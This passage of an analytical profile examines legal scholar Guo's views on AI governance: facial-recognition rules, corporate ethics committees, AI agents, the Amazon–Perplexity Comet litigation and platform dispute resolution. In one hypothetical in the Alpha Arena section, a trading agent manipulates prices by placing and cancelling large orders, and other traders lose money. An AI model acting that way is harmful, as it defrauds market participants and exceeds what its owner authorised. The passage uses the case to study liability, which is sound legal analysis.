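A further provision draws on disability law, Guo's other field, and requires organisations that process the faces of disabled or older people to follow national accessibility rules. Another exempts research and the training of algorithms entirely, which CSET calls a loophole. A company can apparently train a system on millions of faces without meeting any of the duties in the table.

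Compared with practice in 2021, the measures give customers of state-owned firms a clearer right to refuse, but leave the public security exception about as wide as it was. This comparison with the problem Luo and Guo described does not show whether the government adopted their recommendations.

### Companies as their own judges

The 2025 measures also require risk management much like the kind Guo had proposed. Before an organisation uses facial recognition, it must assess the effect on people's rights, the danger of leaks and misuse, and whether its safeguards are proportionate to the risk. It must keep the assessment for at least three years. But the organisation writes the assessment itself, and it need not file it with anyone if fewer than 100,000 faces are involved.

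Company ethics committees have the same weakness. Their members usually depend on the company for their positions, and the company earns money from the product they are reviewing. In *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk"), published in the same month as Guo's book, Wang Yanyu (2020) listed the failure of ethical constraints and of corporate self-governance among the reasons existing methods would not contain the growing risks of AI. Other Chinese scholars have since studied "ethics washing", in which a company talks about ethics mainly for show. Yang Jin and Du Yanyong distinguish hypocrisy in the company's motives from falsity in the results, a useful distinction because a sincere committee can still achieve nothing.

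Guo's own work on corporate law strengthens the objection. In 2016 he argued that a charter clause protecting small shareholders gives them little protection if the dominant shareholder can vote to remove it. Similarly, a board that voluntarily sets up an ethics committee can usually abolish it or replace the members who object. Users are in a weaker position than small shareholders because they have no vote.

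His texts partly answer this. He ends the book with the role of the law, after sections on alertness to risk and on planning a response, so he did not leave the whole task to companies. In the 2018 white paper, he had also called for supervision of companies' algorithms. Together, these suggest that the company should look for harms and an outsider should check its work. There are good practical reasons for this division, because a committee inside the company can see a product before its release, when changes are easier to make, and regulators often lack the staff and technical knowledge to do the same for every system.

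The reply works only if the outsider can see what the committee saw. Guo's 2018 position makes this harder, because it allowed companies to keep their core parameters secret. It also matters whether the committee can stop a product and whether anyone may publish the committee's objections.

China's compulsory ethics reviews deal with part of the problem. *Ethical oversight aims at AI for common good* (2026), in the state-run *China Daily*, presents the trial rules of April 2026 as a response to algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and autonomous decision-making. A company that is required to hold reviews can no longer abolish them when they become inconvenient. But MIIT's draft still let the company choose between its own committee and a paid outsider. An outside reviewer is somewhat better than a committee of employees, but the company can switch to a more lenient one.

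## Where does he work now, and what has he argued since leaving Renmin?

Guo is a visiting scholar at Harvard. The latest dated evidence is IAPP's programme entry for *Competing Models, Converging Risks*, a conference session on 25 June 2026. It lists him at the Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies and at East Asian Legal Studies, part of Harvard Law School. The Fairbank Center dates his appointment there only to 2024–25, but the student editors of the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review also described him as a current visiting scholar in autumn 2025, so he has probably stayed beyond the first year.

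The same editors called him "formerly" a professor at Renmin, so he left between 2023, when a conference still listed him there, and autumn 2025. None of these sources gives a reason.

The June 2026 session compared China's rules on data, platforms and AI with those of other countries. The other discussant was Mark Wu, a Harvard law professor. Guo described his work in similar terms to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, calling himself a translator who explains Chinese law and politics to Americans, a bridge-builder between scholars, and a critic of how law enables and restrains power everywhere, "not just 'other people's' regimes".

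He gave his recent views on AI in that interview, where he also discussed his article "A New Theory of Rights and Boundaries Between the Collective and Individual".

### What ethical principles leave out

Guo argues that many AI principles do not address the larger change. His example is an AI agent, a system that acts for a person with little supervision of each step. The same agent that browses a shopping site could also trade in a financial market or handle a customer service dispute.

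Suppose a woman lets one company's agent shop, make financial trades and handle a consumer dispute for her. The shop's terms govern the agent's access, a financial regulator watches the trades, and consumer law covers the dispute. Each set of rules might work well without anyone having considered how much of her life one company's software now runs. Guo says that AI shifts power and creates responsibility gaps, because people and machines make decisions together and it becomes unclear who should answer for them.

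This criticism also applies to his own earlier proposal, ethical risk management, which works on one system at a time. A committee that monitors a news feed would not notice a change spread over shopping, finance and the courts. He does not say in the interview whether he still supports the proposal. There is a good case for keeping it, since a company can measure whether its software refuses too many loans, but it is hard to see what anyone would measure to track "the bigger picture".

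Guo offers "the Delta framework and the idea of human flourishing" as the broader background that principles lack. He says he discusses both in the article, but in the interview he does not define either or say where the framework comes from. He may mean the University of Notre Dame's *DELTA*, which the philosopher Meghan Sullivan launched in September 2025 at a summit on AI, faith and human flourishing. Its letters stand for dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency. Its aim is for Christian institutions to look beyond an "ethical floor" of safety, privacy and transparency. The name, the date and the criticism of ordinary principles all fit, but the match is a guess, and Sullivan's definitions are not evidence of what Guo believes.

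### Yan Fu and the missing vocabulary

Guo compares the present with the time in the late Qing dynasty when Yan Fu translated John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* into Chinese. Mill wrote about how far society may rightly interfere with an individual. Yan Fu's term for this was *qun-ji-quan-jie*, which Guo renders as the boundary between the collective and the individual, and the title of Guo's article echoes it. Guo says Yan Fu had to invent new words because reality had changed, and thinks lawyers now have to do the same for agency, accountability and the boundary itself, "in a world where not all actors are human".

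The parallel is imperfect. Yan Fu had a finished English book whose concepts were already worked out, but today's lawyers have no such original to translate. Lawyers have also dealt with non-human actors for centuries. Guo's work in corporate law concerns one of them, the company, which can own property, sign contracts and go to court.

Guo could answer that a company acts through directors and employees, and a judge can ask them what they meant to do. An AI agent, however, may take a step that no person chose or knew about. Whether this calls for new legal concepts depends on how well existing ones handle real disputes, and Guo discusses two examples.

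### Amazon against the maker of Comet

Guo's first example is Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a complete browser with an optional AI assistant. He mistakenly calls the case "Comet v. Amazon" and describes Comet as a browser extension. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) dates the suit to 4 November 2025, so the case was very new when Guo discussed it, and no court had yet ruled on it.

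The details of how Comet works decided the appeal. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains them. Comet runs on the user's own computer. If the user asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon for under $30, the Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which result to click. The Assistant clicks, the browser fetches the next page from Amazon, and the cycle repeats.

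Amazon had tried to block the Assistant and sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop. When neither worked, it sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. It complained that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. The Assistant had the customers' permission, but not Amazon's. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the trial court accepted this argument on 9 March 2026 and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. The judge thought the question was close.

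The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. It held that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The user gains access, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not count as the intruder either, since the statute concerns access by a person and not by a tool, however advanced. The judges also worried that, because the statute carries criminal penalties, a customer who asked Comet to buy a kettle might have helped commit a crime on Amazon's reading.

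McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, thought the appeals court shared his low opinion of the trial court's reasoning. Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

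On 21 September, Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported Amazon's new accusation that Perplexity had told the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted. If Amazon is disputing the finding that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and can prove its accusation, the August ruling loses its factual basis. Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store.

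### Did the old concepts cope?

In his 2020 book, Guo argued that AI differs in kind from a tool because it takes part in decisions. The Ninth Circuit treated the Assistant as a tool and reached a workable answer without new vocabulary, which counts somewhat against him. But the judges were asking who had entered Amazon's computers, while Guo asks who made the decision. If the Assistant misreads the page and orders a $300 kettle, the user has still "accessed" Amazon under this ruling, though she hardly decided to spend $300. The court did not say who should bear that loss.

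The ruling supports Guo better in another way. Wilson Sonsini advises agent developers not to connect their own servers directly to the websites their agents visit. If a rival agent ran entirely on its maker's servers and bought the same kettle for the same customer, the maker's computers would be contacting Amazon's, and the maker might lose. Nothing that matters to the shopper would have changed, and Amazon would have the same reasons to object. It seems odd for the lawfulness of AI shopping to depend on where the software runs, and it does so because a law about break-ins is being applied to a dispute over who may shop for whom.

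Before any of these rulings, Guo said that resolving the Comet case would not settle the issues it raises. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left tort claims open, and Wilson Sonsini says Perplexity could still face contract and intellectual property claims too. This caution is defensible because a narrow ruling does less damage if it proves mistaken, and legislators are better placed than three judges to design rules for a whole technology.

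### Alpha Arena and the responsibility gap

The second example is Alpha Arena, which Guo describes as an experiment with "a crypto exchange where AI agents trade autonomously". He does not name the organisers or say how the agents performed, how much money they handled or whether the experiment led to any legal dispute. The example is therefore useful as an illustration, but it is not evidence that courts are failing.

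The trading agent is a stronger illustration than Comet because a shopper usually asks for a particular thing, whereas the owner of a trading agent may set only a goal. Suppose a man gives an agent $10,000 and tells it to make a profit. The agent finds that it can move the price by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone accepts, and other traders lose money. If a human trader had done this, prosecutors would try to prove an intent to deceive. But here the owner had never heard of the trick, the developer never programmed it, and a court cannot question the agent about its intentions as it could question an employee.

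A legislature could deal with much of this through an old idea, making the owner pay for any damage the agent does, whatever he intended. The other traders would get their money back if he could afford it. But he might fairly object that the developer could have prevented the trick and he couldn't. In 2018 Guo had wanted rules that divided such duties between makers and users. In the interview he identifies the gap but doesn't say how to divide the liability, which is what a court or legislature would most need to know.

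### When a platform acts as the court

Guo is also interested in the use of AI to decide disputes. China had "smart court" projects for settling disputes online as early as 2017 and 2018, and Beijing had its own Internet Court. Alibaba also ran a pilot programme that, by his account, processed more than 90 per cent of small claims. He doesn't say over what period, or how many of those claims the software decided by itself.

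He worries that legal authority may have moved from public courts to private platforms. A court applies rules that anyone can look up, while a platform may use an algorithm that neither the buyer nor the seller can inspect. If a platform settles nine complaints in ten, its procedure is in effect the only law most of its customers will encounter. Unlike a judge, the platform also has an interest in keeping its sellers and buyers.

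Few people would go to court over a broken kettle, so the realistic alternative to the platform may be no remedy. Guo does not call for a ban. He expects AI to become more integrated into legal work and says this raises questions about legitimacy, transparency and what "legal judgment" means.

### Private AI firms and the Party-state

Guo said the next turning point in Chinese corporate governance would be closely connected to AI. He compares AI to electricity or the internet, as general infrastructure that can reshape finance, logistics and public services. State-owned enterprises have long dominated the sectors China considers most strategic, such as energy, banking and telecommunications. But many leading AI companies are private or "quasi-private", even if they keep close ties to the state. Guo asks how the Party-state will fit these companies into its long-term strategy without stifling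 innovation.

Guo leaves the question open, and his thesis that corporatization is a political project answers it only partly. A private AI company may have no state shareholder, so the bargaining would have to happen through licences, contracts, regulation and access to state customers. If Milhaupt and Zheng are right about the state's hold over private firms, the state may be able to direct AI companies without owning them. The difficult part would then be the one Guo mentions last, leaving the companies enough freedom to keep up with OpenAI and Google. He thinks Chinese models are close behind those two, and he names Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek among the developers.

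Guo also asks whose values the models will reflect once companies and public bodies use them in finance, social media, administration and security, which he calls the problem of value alignment. Researchers often use the phrase for the technical problem of making a system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Guo's question is political and would remain even if engineers solved the technical problem.

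For example, a state-owned bank might build its loan adviser on a private company's model. The developer wants a product that sells, the bank wants loans repaid, a regulator may want credit to go to favoured industries, and the customer wants advice that is good for her. Even a perfectly obedient model would have to rank these aims, and somebody has to choose the ranking. In 2018 Guo's answer was the interests and morals of most people. He does not repeat it in the interview, which seems wise, because that standard does little for a disabled customer whose needs differ from the majority's.

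He also expects companies to take part in transnational AI governance and to need structures that satisfy both the market and the Party-state. He does not describe such a structure or say which should prevail when the two conflict.

### Loss of control and catastrophic risk

In the interview, Guo never discusses the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI or that it could cause a catastrophe. He comes closest when he lists AI among the pressures on the rule of law, alongside authoritarian resurgence, rivalry between the United States and China, ecological crisis and inequality. He fears that societies will keep "the shell of past arrangements" while stable public rules stop protecting people from arbitrary power.

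Some of his concerns would matter to people worried about losing control of AI, especially his concern that decisions are moving into algorithms that outsiders cannot inspect. But he treats this as a question of who holds power and who is responsible for harm, and he assumes throughout that people can still rewrite the rules. He urges law students to become "co-authors of new legal frameworks", which suggests he does not expect machines to take those decisions away from people.
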